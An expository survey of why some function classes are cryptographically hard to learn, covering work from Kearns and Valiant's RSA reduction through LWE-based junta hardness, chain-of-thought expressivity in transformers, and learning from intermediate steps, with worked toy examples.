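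In the RSA system, Alice chooses two large primes $p$ and $q$ and publishes their product $N$ and an exponent $e$. A message is a number $x$ below $N$, and its encryption is $x^e \bmod N$, the remainder when $x^e$ is divided by $N$. To decrypt, Alice raises the result to a secret exponent $d$ modulo $N$, where $d$ is chosen so that $ed$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, take $p=3$ and $q=11$, so $N=33$ and $(p-1)(q-1)=20$. If $e=3$, then $d=7$ works, because $3 \times 7 = 21$. The message 4 encrypts to $4^3 \bmod 33 = 31$, and 31 decrypts to $31^7 \bmod 33 = 4$.

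PAC learning uses yes/no labels, so Kearns and Valiant took the last bit of the message as the target. Anyone who could always predict this bit from the ciphertext could recover all of $x$. Multiplying the ciphertext by $2^e$ turns it into an encryption of $2x \bmod N$. Since $N$ is odd, the last bit of $2x \bmod N$ is 0 if $x$ is below $N/2$ and 1 if it is above. The last bit after each further doubling shows which half of the remaining range contains $x$. For example, starting from the ciphertext 31, five multiplications by 8 give encryptions of 8, 16, 32, 31 and 29, whose last bits are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. So $x$ lies between 3.1 and 4.1 and must be 4.

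This procedure needs a predictor that is always right. Werner Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that a predictor with a slight advantage over guessing is enough to recover RSA messages efficiently. So if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn the last bit even weakly.

### Moving work into the input

Up to this point, the argument applies only to circuits that can raise numbers to large powers. The usual way to compute $y^d$ is by repeated squaring, and each squaring has to wait for the one before. With a 2,000-bit exponent, this means about 2,000 squarings in a row. Kearns and Valiant found that they could remove this work from the target function by adding the squares to the input. Instead of just the ciphertext $y$, each example lists

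$$y,\quad y^2 \bmod N,\quad y^4 \bmod N,\quad y^8 \bmod N,\ \ldots$$

together with $N$ and $e$. Decryption then only has to multiply the right entries. Since $7 = 1 + 2 + 4$, Alice needs the first three entries in the toy example. For the ciphertext 31 these are 31, 4 and 16. Their product is 1,984, which leaves 4 when divided by 33.

| Message (hidden) | First three entries in the input | Label |
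|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31, 4, 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 26, 16, 25 | 1 |
| 7 | 13, 4, 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 17, 25, 31 | 0 |

The full list continues until it covers every exponent that $d$ could be, so its length reveals nothing about $d$. The squares don't help Eve either, because she could have computed them from the ciphertext herself. Servedio quotes Dana Angluin's description of such work as "computationally onerous but cryptographically irrelevant". Including the squares lengthens each example to as many as $4l^2 + 8l + 2$ bits for primes of $l$ bits, or about 4.2 million bits for 1,024-bit primes. This length is still polynomial in $l$, so the theorem still holds.

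The squares in the trace do not depend on the key, but the running product does. If the list for the ciphertext 31 has five entries (31, 4, 16, 25, 31), the running product is 31, 25, 4, 4, 4. It changes at the second and third entries and then stays the same, so Alice used the first three entries and $d$ is 7. A learner that saw these values could work out the secret key.

### Formulas, automata and threshold circuits

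The remaining task is to multiply a list of numbers and take the remainder. Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover showed in 1986 that circuits of logarithmic depth can do this, which let Kearns and Valiant extend the hardness result to much simpler classes of functions.

Boolean formulas are circuits in which each gate passes its output to only one other gate. Any circuit can be turned into a formula by copying gates as needed. A formula of depth $c \log_2 n$ has at most $n^c$ places for input bits, so a logarithmic-depth circuit becomes a formula of polynomial size. Polynomial-size formulas are therefore hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant noted that they remain hard to learn even if they have no NOT gates and use each variable only once. This is because we can lengthen the input again to include many copies of each bit and its opposite, so that every place in the formula has its own variable.

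A deterministic finite automaton reads its input bits once, from left to right, and can remember only which of a limited number of states it is in. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1988 that an efficient learner for automata would yield one for formulas. Their construction repeats the input many times, so that an automaton, which can't go back to an earlier bit, can read it again in the next copy. Since formulas are hard to learn, automata with polynomially many states are too.

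Threshold circuits, which Kearns and Valiant described as simplified neural networks, have gates that output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. These circuits can do the multiplication in a fixed number of layers, however long the key is, so a function doesn't need many layers to be hard to learn.

For all three classes, Kearns and Valiant also proved hardness from the assumption that factoring Blum integers is infeasible. Blum integers are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. None of these proofs shows that a typical input is hard, because the hard distributions contain only inputs with a special structure, such as lists of squares, that random strings of bits almost never have.

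### Why asking questions may not help

Angluin showed in 1987 that automata become efficiently learnable if the learner may ask for the label of any input it chooses. The RSA argument leaves open whether such queries would also help with formulas, because Eve can supply the learner with random examples but would have to decrypt ciphertexts she did not make to answer its queries.

In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), Angluin and Kharitonov closed this gap with stronger encryption. Querying a decryption function amounts to a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker may have ciphertexts decrypted before trying to break a new one. Moni Naor and Moti Yung had recently designed a public-key system that withstands such attacks. Using this system and later refinements, Angluin and Kharitonov proved that formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits stay hard to learn with queries,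 under the same assumptions Kearns and Valiant had used. They also showed that unions of several automata are not learnable with queries, although a single automaton is.

They couldn't show that DNF formulas are hard to learn, but they gave evidence that queries wouldn't help. Their argument uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the owner of a secret key can produce. It is easiest to describe for formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which are ANDs of ORs. Any CNF formula on inputs $x$ can be turned into a larger one whose input also contains a signature for $x$ and a step-by-step record of checking it. The larger formula outputs 1 only if the original formula does, the signature is valid, and the record is correct. Random training examples come with valid signatures. If the learner asks about a new $x$, the answer is always 0, which tells it nothing about the original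 formula, unless it can forge a signature for $x$.

So if one-way functions exist that small circuits can't invert, queries can't make CNF formulas learnable if they aren't learnable without them, at least when the formulas and the distributions are not too complex. The same holds for DNF, since negating a CNF formula gives a DNF formula. The argument needs special distributions, since Servedio reports that Jeffrey Jackson's 1997 algorithm efficiently learns DNF formulas with queries on uniformly random inputs.

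Other simple classes are hard even when the inputs are uniformly random and the learner can make queries. Michael Kharitonov proved this in 1993 for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and Naor and Omer Reingold later proved it for threshold circuits of depth 5. Both proofs assume that Blum integers are hard to factor. *Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Monotone Functions* (Dachman-Soled, Lee and colleagues, 2009) proves it for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

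The proof starts with inputs in which exactly half the bits are 1. Changing only 0s to 1s can't turn one such input into another, so a monotone function may label them in any way, including pseudorandomly. Only about 8% of 100-bit inputs have this form, so a learner could still do well on the rest. The proof then combines many copies of the function in a way that amplifies the difficulty. No efficient learner can predict the resulting functions on $n$-bit inputs with an advantage over guessing much larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is close to the strongest hardness possible for monotone functions.

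### From factoring to lattices and random formulas

Kearns and Valiant's general method is to find a public-key system whose decryption function belongs to the class in question, so simpler decryption functions give stronger results. Klivans and Sherstov, in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2009), used two systems by Oded Regev based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest distance between two points of a lattice, even approximately, seems infeasible. Lattice problems also have an advantage over factoring, because an algorithm that solved a noticeable fraction of them could solve every one.

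A halfspace is a rule that outputs yes when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a cut-off, and an intersection of halfspaces outputs yes when all its halfspaces do. A single halfspace is easy to learn, but Klivans and Sherstov proved that intersections of $n^\varepsilon$ halfspaces are hard to learn for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Regev's decryption functions are too complex for such intersections to compute directly, so part of the computation is again done when preparing the input. An intersection of quadratic rules can decrypt suitably prepared inputs, and adding the product of every pair of bits to the input makes those rules linear. The method did not extend to DNF, because the decryption functions include a parity over many bits, which takes exponentially many terms to write as a DNF formula.

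In 2014, Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz found an approach that uses no encryption. A random logical formula with enough conditions almost certainly has no solution, but proving this may be infeasible. They showed how to turn formulas into labelled examples so that a successful learner could distinguish a solvable formula from a random one. As Servedio recounts, their assumption was too strong, and others soon refuted it with an efficient algorithm. In 2016, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that DNF formulas are hard to learn under a more standard assumption about random $k$-SAT, the problem of satisfying many random clauses that each OR together $k$ conditions. This theorem required formulas with more than about $\log n$ terms, whereas the 2014 result had covered any growing number of terms.

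In 2021, Daniely and Gal Vardi recovered the stronger conclusion using local pseudorandom generators. Such a generator turns a seed of $n$ random bits into many more bits that look random, and each output bit depends on only a fixed number $k$ of seed bits. It has polynomial stretch if it produces $n^s$ bits for some $s > 1$. In the corresponding learning problem, the seed is secret, each input lists the $k$ seed positions that determine one output bit, and the label is that bit. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish the labels from random bits, no efficient learner can predict them.

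The target function has a short DNF formula if the input encodes each position as a row of $n$ bits with a single 1 at that position. Suppose the seed is 0110. Then "the seed bit at this position is 1" means that the 1 in the row is not at position 1 or 4, which is a conjunction. The formula needs one such term for each combination of $k$ seed bits that produces a 1. One well-known candidate computes $a \oplus b \oplus c \oplus (d \wedge e)$ from five seed bits, where $\oplus$ is XOR and $\wedge$ is AND. Half of the 32 combinations produce a 1, so 16 terms are enough. With a fixed $k$, the generator can only rule out learners that use up to $n^s$ examples. To rule out every polynomial-time learner, $k$ and the number of terms have to grow with $n$, but they can grow arbitrarily slowly.

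*Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) considers local generators a less standard assumption and goes back to assuming that lattice problems are hard. If they take exponential time even on a quantum computer, then intersections of more than about $\log\log n$ halfspaces are hard to learn. For an intersection of just two halfspaces, nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works for every distribution, and nobody has good evidence that none exists.

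The table lists the main results for learners that may use any efficient hypothesis. "More than" a function of $n$ means growing faster than any constant multiple of it.

| Class that is hard to learn | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas, finite automata, constant-depth threshold circuits | RSA is secure, or factoring Blum integers is hard | Kearns and Valiant |
| Formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits, even with queries | The same | Angluin and Kharitonov |
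| Monotone circuits, even with queries and uniform inputs | One-way functions exist | Dachman-Soled and colleagues |
| Intersections of $n^\varepsilon$ halfspaces | Lattice problems are hard | Klivans and Sherstov |
| DNF with more than $\log n$ terms | Refuting random $k$-SAT formulas is hard | Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2016) |
| DNF with any growing number of terms | Local pseudorandom generators with polynomial stretch exist | Daniely and Vardi (2021) |
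| Intersections of more than $\log\log n$ halfspaces | Lattice problems take exponential time | Tiegel |
| Functions of more than $\log\log n \cdot \log\log\log n$ of the input bits | Learning with errors takes exponential time | Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* |

### Hiding a key in the choice of bits

The functions in the last row are juntas, which depend on only a few of their input bits, but the learner doesn't know which ones. Suppose 20 bits out of a million determine the label. About 73 million examples are enough for 1% error and 99% confidence, by the finite-class formula. But there are about $4 \times 10^{101}$ ways to choose the 20 bits, and the best general method known is essentially to try them all.

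Vardi, who developed the results with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, proved that juntas are hard to learn by taking the idea of a longer input much further. The proof assumes that a problem called learning with errors (LWE) is hard. In LWE, there is a secret list $s$ of $n$ whole numbers from 0 to $q-1$. Each equation gives $n$ random coefficients and the sum of the secret numbers weighted by those coefficients, modulo $q$, with a small random error added. School algebra could recover $s$ from about $n$ equations if there were no errors, but the errors seem to make the equations infeasible to tell from random numbers.

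One of Regev's encryption systems uses a list of such equations as the public key. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations, which gives new coefficients $u$ and a total $w$. If the bit is 1, the sender also adds $q/2$ to $w$. To decrypt, the owner of $s$ subtracts the weighted sum $u \cdot s$ from $w$. A result near 0 means the bit is 0, and a result near $q/2$ means it is 1.

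For example, let $q = 16$, $s = (3,5,2,7)$ and $u = (4,1,7,2)$. The weighted sum is $12 + 5 + 14 + 14 = 45$, or 13 modulo 16. If the sender encrypts a 1 and the errors add up to 1, then $w = 13 + 8 + 1 = 22$, or 6 modulo 16. Subtracting 13 gives $-7$, or 9 modulo 16, which is close to 8, so the owner reads a 1.

This calculation uses every number in $u$. To use less of the input, Vardi's construction splits $u$ into blocks, here $(4,1)$ and $(7,2)$, and gives the learner a table for each. The first table contains $4a + b \bmod 16$ for all 256 pairs $(a,b)$, and the second contains $7a + 2b \bmod 16$ for the same pairs. The owner looks up $(3,5)$ in the first table and finds 1, then looks up $(2,7)$ in the second and finds 12. These add up to 13, as before. Decryption reads only 12 of the input's 2,052 bits, which make up the two table entries and $w$. The secret key determines the positions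 of these bits, which are the same in every example. Anyone can compute the tables from $u$ without the key.

Longer blocks mean fewer entries to read but far larger tables. Vardi also rounds the entries, since decryption only has to distinguish values near 0 from values near $q/2$.

If an efficient algorithm could learn juntas, one could use its success rate to tell whether a list contains LWE equations or random numbers. One would use the list as a public key, encrypt random bits, build the tables and train the learner. If the list contains LWE equations, the labels follow a junta and the learner can predict new ones. With a typical key, the errors are too small to spoil any decryption, so no labels are wrong, however many examples the learner uses. If the list is random, the ciphertexts contain almost no information about the bits, and the learner can do no better than guess.

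The tables are so large that the number of input bits $N$ is almost exponential in $n$, so the proof has to assume that LWE withstands attacks that run for nearly exponential time. This is a stronger assumption than Klivans and Sherstov made, but it gives nearly tight limits. For juntas on $\log N$ bits, the known algorithms take time $N^{O(\log N)}$, and under the exponential-time assumption no algorithm can achieve $N^{o(\log N/(\log\log N)^2)}$. The same limit applies to decision trees with up to $N$ leaves, which test one input bit at a time, choose the next bit based on the results so far, and give the label at a leaf. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson had already shown in 2010 that such juntas and trees are hard to learn, but they relied on two new assumptions.

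Vardi's result also covers DNF formulas, which Klivans and Sherstov could not prove hard to learn. Any function of $K$ bits has a DNF formula with at most $2^K$ terms, so even a parity has a short DNF formula if it involves few enough bits.

Juntas are much easier to learn with queries. A learner can start with two inputs that have different labels and query an input halfway between them, which matches each on half of the differing bits. The new label must differ from one of the original two, so the bits that separate those two inputs include a relevant one. Repeating this step halves the candidates each time, so about 20 queries isolate a relevant bit among a million. The hardness also depends on the inputs being made of tables. Vardi leaves open whether juntas are hard to learn from uniformly random examples.

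## Is it the length of the computation that makes learning hard?

Length alone does not determine how hard a computation is to learn, since some very long computations are easy to learn and some very short ones are hard. These cases don't fit a common explanation for the hardness results, which is that a long hidden computation scrambles the input until nobody can work back from the answer.

Suppose a labeller produces each label by running a known program a million times, feeding each run the output of the one before. The program has 16 possible settings, and the learner knows everything except which one the labeller uses. It can try all 16 and keep one that reproduces the labels. By the finite-class formula, 738 examples are enough for 1% error and 99% confidence. If each of the million runs takes a microsecond, testing every setting on every example takes about 3.3 hours.

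Doubling the number of runs would double this time, but so would adding a single bit to the unknown setting. With $k$ unknown bits, $T$ runs per label and $m$ examples, the search takes

$$2^k \cdot T \cdot m$$

runs. The length of the computation is only a factor, while the number of unknown bits is an exponent. The pseudorandom tree functions need just 128 calls to the generator, but their key has 128 bits.

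### Short computations that are hard to learn

Two layers of gates can be enough to make a function hard to learn. Intersections of halfspaces and DNF formulas have only two layers, and both are hard to learn under the lattice and generator assumptions described earlier.

Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for learning general circuits with two layers of threshold gates, despite major efforts, according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026). A provably correct algorithm would be hard to find, according to the survey, partly because any non-trivial learner for a class yields functions that the class cannot compute, and nobody knows how to prove such limits for polynomial-size circuits of this kind.

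The gates in these examples can read any number of bits. If each gate reads only two, a circuit of depth $D$ depends on at most $2^D$ input bits. For a fixed $D$, a learner can try every choice of those bits in polynomial time, so the depth of a hard function must grow with the number of input bits. But the depth can grow very slowly, because Vardi's hard juntas depend on only slightly more than $\log\log N$ of their $N$ input bits.

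### How repetition makes an easy rule hard

A single halfspace, or linear threshold rule, is easy to learn. It outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the input bits reaches a cut-off. Each example therefore gives one linear inequality in the unknown weights and cut-off, and linear programming can solve the inequalities together.

The rule now appends its output to the string and reads the longer string again. In a made-up example, the weights on the last five bits are 2, 1, 2, 1 and −3, from left to right, and the cut-off is 2. We write a 0 after each of the two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$.

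| $x_1x_2$ | Padded input | Output of step 1 | Output of step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0010 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1000 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1010 | 1 | 0 |

At step 1, both input bits line up with weights of 1, so the rule computes their AND. The string is then one bit longer, so each input bit lines up with a different weight than before. At step 2, the input bits have weights of 2 and the AND has a weight of −3, so the rule computes XOR. A single application of the rule can't compute XOR. The cut-off would have to be positive for 00 to give 0, and each input bit's weight would have to reach it alone for 01 and 10 to give 1, but then the two weights together would also reach it and 11 would give 1 instead of 0.

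A learner given only the last bit can no longer write down one linear inequality per example. If the input is 1010 and the answer is 0, step 1 could have produced a 0 or a 1, and each possibility leads to different inequalities. With $T$ steps, each example has $2^{T-1}$ possible sequences of intermediate bits. For 20 steps and 100 examples, there are $2^{1900}$ combinations.

This rules out the obvious use of linear programming. Joshi and colleagues proved that no other efficient method works either, if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn. Under that assumption, even weak learning is infeasible, whatever form the hypothesis takes.

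The proof extends the XOR example to whole circuits. For any circuit of a given size and depth, some choice of weights makes the repeated rule compute the same function, and the input is padded the same way for every such circuit. Anyone with examples of an unknown circuit could therefore pad the inputs and give the padded examples to a learner for repeated threshold rules, whose hypothesis would predict the circuit's output.

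The difficulty in the simulation is that every step uses the same weights, shifted by one place. Joshi and colleagues keep the gates from interfering by putting long runs of zeros between their outputs. The padded input begins with a 1, which lines up with a different weight at each step. Whenever no gate is due, that weight is a large negative number, which forces the output to be 0. The gaps grow by a factor of about $s$ from one layer to the next, where $s$ is the number of gates. For $n$ input bits and depth $L$, the simulation takes up to

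$$(s+2)^L(n+1)$$

steps. With 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, the bound is about $10^8$ steps at depth 2 and $10^{17}$ at depth 5. It is polynomial for any fixed depth, which is all the theorem needs, but Joshi and colleagues left open whether a cheaper simulation exists.

*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) gives a construction for which the resources it needs do not depend on depth. When a gate reads an earlier gate's output, the number of steps between them determines which weight applies. If three gates write their outputs at steps 1, 2 and 3, gate 2 reads gate 1's output from one step back and gate 3 reads gate 2's output from one step back, so both connections have to use the same weight. If the gates write at steps 1, 2 and 4 instead, the distances between them are 1, 2 and 3, so each connection can have its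 own weight.

A Sidon set is a set of numbers whose pairwise differences are all different. In 1941, Paul Erdős and Pál Turán showed how to find $s$ such numbers that are all at most on the order of $s^2$. The simulation therefore takes on the order of $s^2$ steps, or about a million for 1,000 gates, regardless of depth.

It cannot be much shorter if each connection in the circuit uses its own weight directly. In a chain of 1,000 gates, the 999 gaps between neighbours must all differ, so they total at least $1 + 2 + \cdots + 999 = 499{,}500$ steps.

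The more efficient simulation also strengthens the hardness result. It works for every polynomial-size circuit, including those that compute pseudorandom functions, so repeated threshold rules are hard to learn from input-output pairs if any one-way function exists.

The rule doesn't have to repeat many times for learning to be hard. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a two-layer circuit of $s$ gates in $2s-1$ steps. If local pseudorandom generators exist, learning is hard even when the number of steps grows arbitrarily slowly with the number of weights. Whether a fixed number of steps is enough to make learning hard remains open.

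### Unknown parts that combine before anyone sees them

A computation might have 100 stages, each with its own dial of 16 settings. A learner that sees the output of every stage can test the dials one at a time, which takes at most 1,600 trials. A learner that sees only the final output faces $16^{100}$ combinations, or about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$. The computation is equally long in both cases, but the number of unknown parts that combine before the learner observes anything rises from one to 100.

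A theorem in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) fits this account. The task is to compose permutations given in the input with hidden ones, $k$ times over. The theorem covers statistical-query learners, which receive approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples, roughly as gradient descent and many other training methods do. For such a learner, either the computing time or the number of examples must grow exponentially with $k$.

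Having many unknown parts does not always make learning hard, though. The parity of a secret subset of 100 input bits is easy to learn, even though there are $2^{100}$ possible subsets and the label depends on all the chosen bits. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknowns, one for each input bit, which is 1 if the bit is in the subset and 0 if not. A little over 100 random examples usually determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about a million operations.

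If some labels are wrong, elimination fails, because adding equations also combines their errors. Finding the subset then becomes the problem of learning parity with noise, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) showed that a single rule, a randomized version of the linear threshold, can produce such labels by computing a noisy parity of $m$ bits in $m+1$ steps. If learning parity with noise is hard, so is learning this rule from its final outputs.

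The number of unknown parts determines how large a brute-force search would be, but the structure of the problem may allow a faster method. A class of computations is hard to learn only if it has many unknown parts and no such method exists.

### Functions that a model cannot compute

A model can also fail because it cannot compute the function, for example for lack of time, even when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose the labels come from squaring a number a million times modulo a large $N$. This rule contains no secret, but if the factors of $N$ are unknown, the only known method is to do the squarings one after another. A hypothesis with time for only a thousand squarings cannot reproduce the labels, however much data the learner had.

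Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the learner's running time grow polynomially with $T$. They also argue for excluding programs with no time limit, since such a program would be useless as a predictor even if the learner already had it.

The other possible reason is lack of depth. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so the transformer takes the same number of consecutive steps to produce one token however long the input is.

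*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that in one pass, such a network with fixed depth and numerical precision can compute only what constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can. This excludes the parity of a long string. With $T$ written steps, the network can compute anything a Boolean circuit of $T$ gates can. At each step, it looks up the two values the next gate needs, computes the gate and writes down the result. The result becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the network can use all its layers again.

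Li and colleagues also trained transformers to compose long sequences of permutations of five objects, a task that researchers widely believe constant-depth threshold circuits cannot do. Some networks learned to write out the partial results before the answer. Others were trained on the same partial results but had to predict each one from the input in a single pass. The networks that wrote out their steps did well, while the others mostly had accuracy around 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. Both groups had the same partial results as training targets, so a lack of information cannot explain the failure.

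Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number of written steps logarithmic in the input length adds little power, while a linear number adds more. Li and colleagues' proof suggests that a logarithmic number adds little because a circuit of polynomial size can check all $2^T$ possible traces of $T$ bits in parallel when $T$ is logarithmic.

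The claim that one pass is not enough for permutations depends on an unproved conjecture about circuits. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit without one. In their task, the prompt lists $L$ functions and the model must output the result of applying them in turn. A language-model transformer with $L$ layers needs a size that grows as a power of the prompt length $n$, but a size that grows as a power of $\log n$ is enough with $L+1$ layers, or with one layer and $L$ written steps.

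But the theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. It rules out $L$-layer networks whose number of attention heads, multiplied by the heads' dimension and the bits of precision, is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, this bound is about 1.06, so it excludes no real network.

More layers or written steps can overcome limits of this kind. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 proof that a transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation if its prompt contains a suitable program and it writes enough steps. But extra layers or steps don't make pseudorandom functions learnable from input-output pairs. A transformer that writes out its steps can compute these functions with the right weights, but no efficient training method can find them.

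### Depth and gradient descent

Deep networks can easily compute some functions that shallow networks need enormous width to compute. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) asked whether gradient descent can learn these functions. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that most reduces the error.

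One example, from Matus Telgarsky, divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ equal stripes and labels them alternately $+1$ and $-1$. A network with $n$ layers can compute the label, because each layer can double the number of stripes. A network with only $\sqrt{n}$ layers and polynomial width can do almost no better than guessing.

Malach and colleagues proved that if three-layer networks of more than polynomial width cannot do noticeably better than guessing on a function, then polynomially many steps of gradient descent barely reduce a deep network's error on it, even when the network is deep enough to compute the function.

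The reason is that the output of a newly initialized network changes gradually with its input, and so does the effect of adjusting any one weight. A wide three-layer network can approximate any such gradual function. If the effect of an adjustment were noticeably correlated with the labels, a three-layer network that approximated this effect could predict them. The theorem assumes this is impossible, so the gradient must be close to zero. With $n = 50$, for example, there are about $10^{15}$ stripes, and the effects of an adjustment on neighbouring stripes almost cancel.

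The theorem requires uniformly random inputs with a fixed number of coordinates, because the width of the three-layer networks grows exponentially with that number. The trained network must also respond smoothly to changes in its weights, which excludes the common ReLU units (they output zero for negative inputs). Gradient descent must use the exact average over all possible inputs.

The theorem does not cover training on random samples of the data, which is how training is done in practice. In 2020, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that training on one example at a time can imitate any efficient PAC learner, with a network designed for the purpose. Telgarsky's function is also easy to learn by other means, because there is only one such function for each $n$ and a learner that knows the family can write it down. The theorem identifies a weakness of one training method, so it establishes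 much less than the hardness results for pseudorandom functions do.

The same paper shows that related methods can fail to learn shallow functions. A two-layer network can compute any parity, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn parities on uniformly random inputs. Gaussian elimination can learn them because it uses individual examples instead of averages.

Needing an extra layer does not always prevent learning either. Several well-known functions are easy for three-layer networks, but two-layer networks need exponential width to approximate them closely. Two-layer networks of moderate size still seem to predict these functions somewhat better than chance, so the argument does not apply to them. Malach and colleagues left open whether networks with three or more layers can learn them to high accuracy.

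## What changes when the learner sees the intermediate steps?

The hardness proofs apply only to learners that see just inputs and final answers. Seeing the values computed along the way is the kind of help Valiant expected a good teacher to give. Learning theory would then determine how large a step the student can manage between one named concept and the next. Valiant saw many familiar ways of learning as mixes of being programmed and learning with no programming at all.

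### Finding the gates one at a time

Suppose each example from the earlier circuit, with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, now lists the output of every gate in the order the circuit computes them. The learner still has to work out which two values each gate reads and which of the 16 types the gate is.

The last gate can take any two of 1,099 earlier values as inputs: the 100 input bits and the outputs of the other 999 gates. That makes 603,351 possible pairs and, with 16 gate types for each pair, about 9.7 million candidates. The learner tries each candidate on the examples and keeps one that always produces the listed output. It can do the same for gate 500 without having found gates 1 to 499, because their true outputs are in the data.

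Testing ten million candidates for each of 1,000 gates would take $10^{10}$ tests, but the actual total is about 3.5 billion because the early gates have fewer values to choose from. When the learner sees the gate outputs, the numbers of candidates for different gates add instead of multiplying, as they did for the 100 dials. Without those outputs, the learner faces about $2^{24{,}200}$ descriptions of whole circuits.

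Each gate has to be very accurate, since 1,000 small errors could add up. If the whole circuit may be wrong on 1% of inputs, it is enough that each gate is wrong on at most one input in 100,000. Even if every gate fails on different inputs, the failures then total 1%. The learner can divide the 1% chance of an unrepresentative sample in the same way. For a single gate, the finite-class formula gives

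$$m = 100{,}000 \times (\ln 9{,}653{,}616 + \ln 100{,}000) \approx 2.76 \text{ million examples},$$

and the same examples serve for all the gates. Running every candidate on every example would take about $10^{16}$ gate operations, or just under four months at a billion operations a second. The actual search would be much shorter, since a candidate that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs survives only about ten examples.

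This is more than the 1.68 million examples that were enough without the gate outputs, but only because the calculation treats each gate separately. Together, the 1,000 chosen gates form a circuit that gives the right final answer on every example, so the earlier calculation applies to it too, and 1.68 million examples are enough. In this case, the gate outputs don't change the number of examples the guarantee requires, but they make an impossibly long computation routine.

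### One lesson at a time

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, described this method and called it "easy but trivial". They objected that it needs a great deal of help from the teacher, who has to supply the value of every sub-concept with every example. In their own model, the teacher gives one lesson per sub-concept. Every lesson uses random inputs from the same distribution, and the teacher labels them only with the value of the current sub-concept. The learner has to compute the values of the earlier sub-concepts itself, using what it learned in the earlier lessons.

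Their example is a simplified version of the rule in American tax law for who counts as a taxpayer's dependent.

| Lesson | Sub-concept |
|---|---|
| 1 | The taxpayer provides over half of the person's support, and the person has not filed a joint return |
| 2 | The person is the taxpayer's child or parent |
| 3 | The person is under 19 or in college |
| 4 | The person's income is below 1,900 dollars, and sub-concept 2 holds |
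| 5 | The person is the taxpayer's child, and sub-concept 3 holds |
| 6 | Sub-concept 4 or sub-concept 5 holds |
| 7 | Sub-concepts 1 and 6 both hold |

Each sub-concept joins two known facts, or their opposites, with AND or OR. Lesson 7 completes the definition.

The learner may have learned an earlier lesson slightly wrong. Suppose its rule from lesson 2 fails to recognize some parents. In lesson 4, the teacher labels one of these parents "yes", but the learner computes sub-concept 2 as false for that person. The correct rule for lesson 4 then seems to contradict the data, so the learner may replace it with a wrong rule that every later lesson would build on.

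In Rivest and Sloan's solution, the learner keeps a list of all the candidates that fit the lesson, instead of picking one. If the teacher's labels are correct, the true rule is on the list. So if all the candidates agree about a new input, their answer must be right, and if they disagree, the learner can tell that it doesn't know the answer. In later lessons, it skips any example on which the candidates on an earlier list disagree, so it never trains on a wrong value. The final program goes through the lists in order and answers "I don't know" at the first disagreement.

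Sloan (1989), in *Computational Learning Theory*, a doctoral thesis, gives the full proof. Let the circuit have $l$ gates and let each gate have at most $K$ candidates. In each lesson, the learner collects

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon'}\left(\ln K + \ln\frac{1}{\delta'}\right) \quad\text{usable examples, with}\quad \varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{lK},\quad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{l}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting program outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Its other outputs are always correct, even if the sample is unlucky. Since $K$ is polynomial in the numbers of inputs and gates, the method works in polynomial time for every polynomial-size circuit, including those that compute pseudorandom functions.

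The error is divided by $K$ as well as by $l$ because up to $K$ candidates may remain on a list. If each candidate is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/(lK)$ of inputs, then the fraction on which any candidate on a given list is wrong is at most $\varepsilon/l$, and the fraction on which candidates disagree within any of the $l$ lists is at most $\varepsilon$. For the 1,000-gate circuit, this comes to about 27 trillion examples per lesson. That number grows only polynomially, but it is far from practical. The proof allows for millions of wrong candidates that survive the lesson and all fail on different inputs, so the number actually needed could be much lower.

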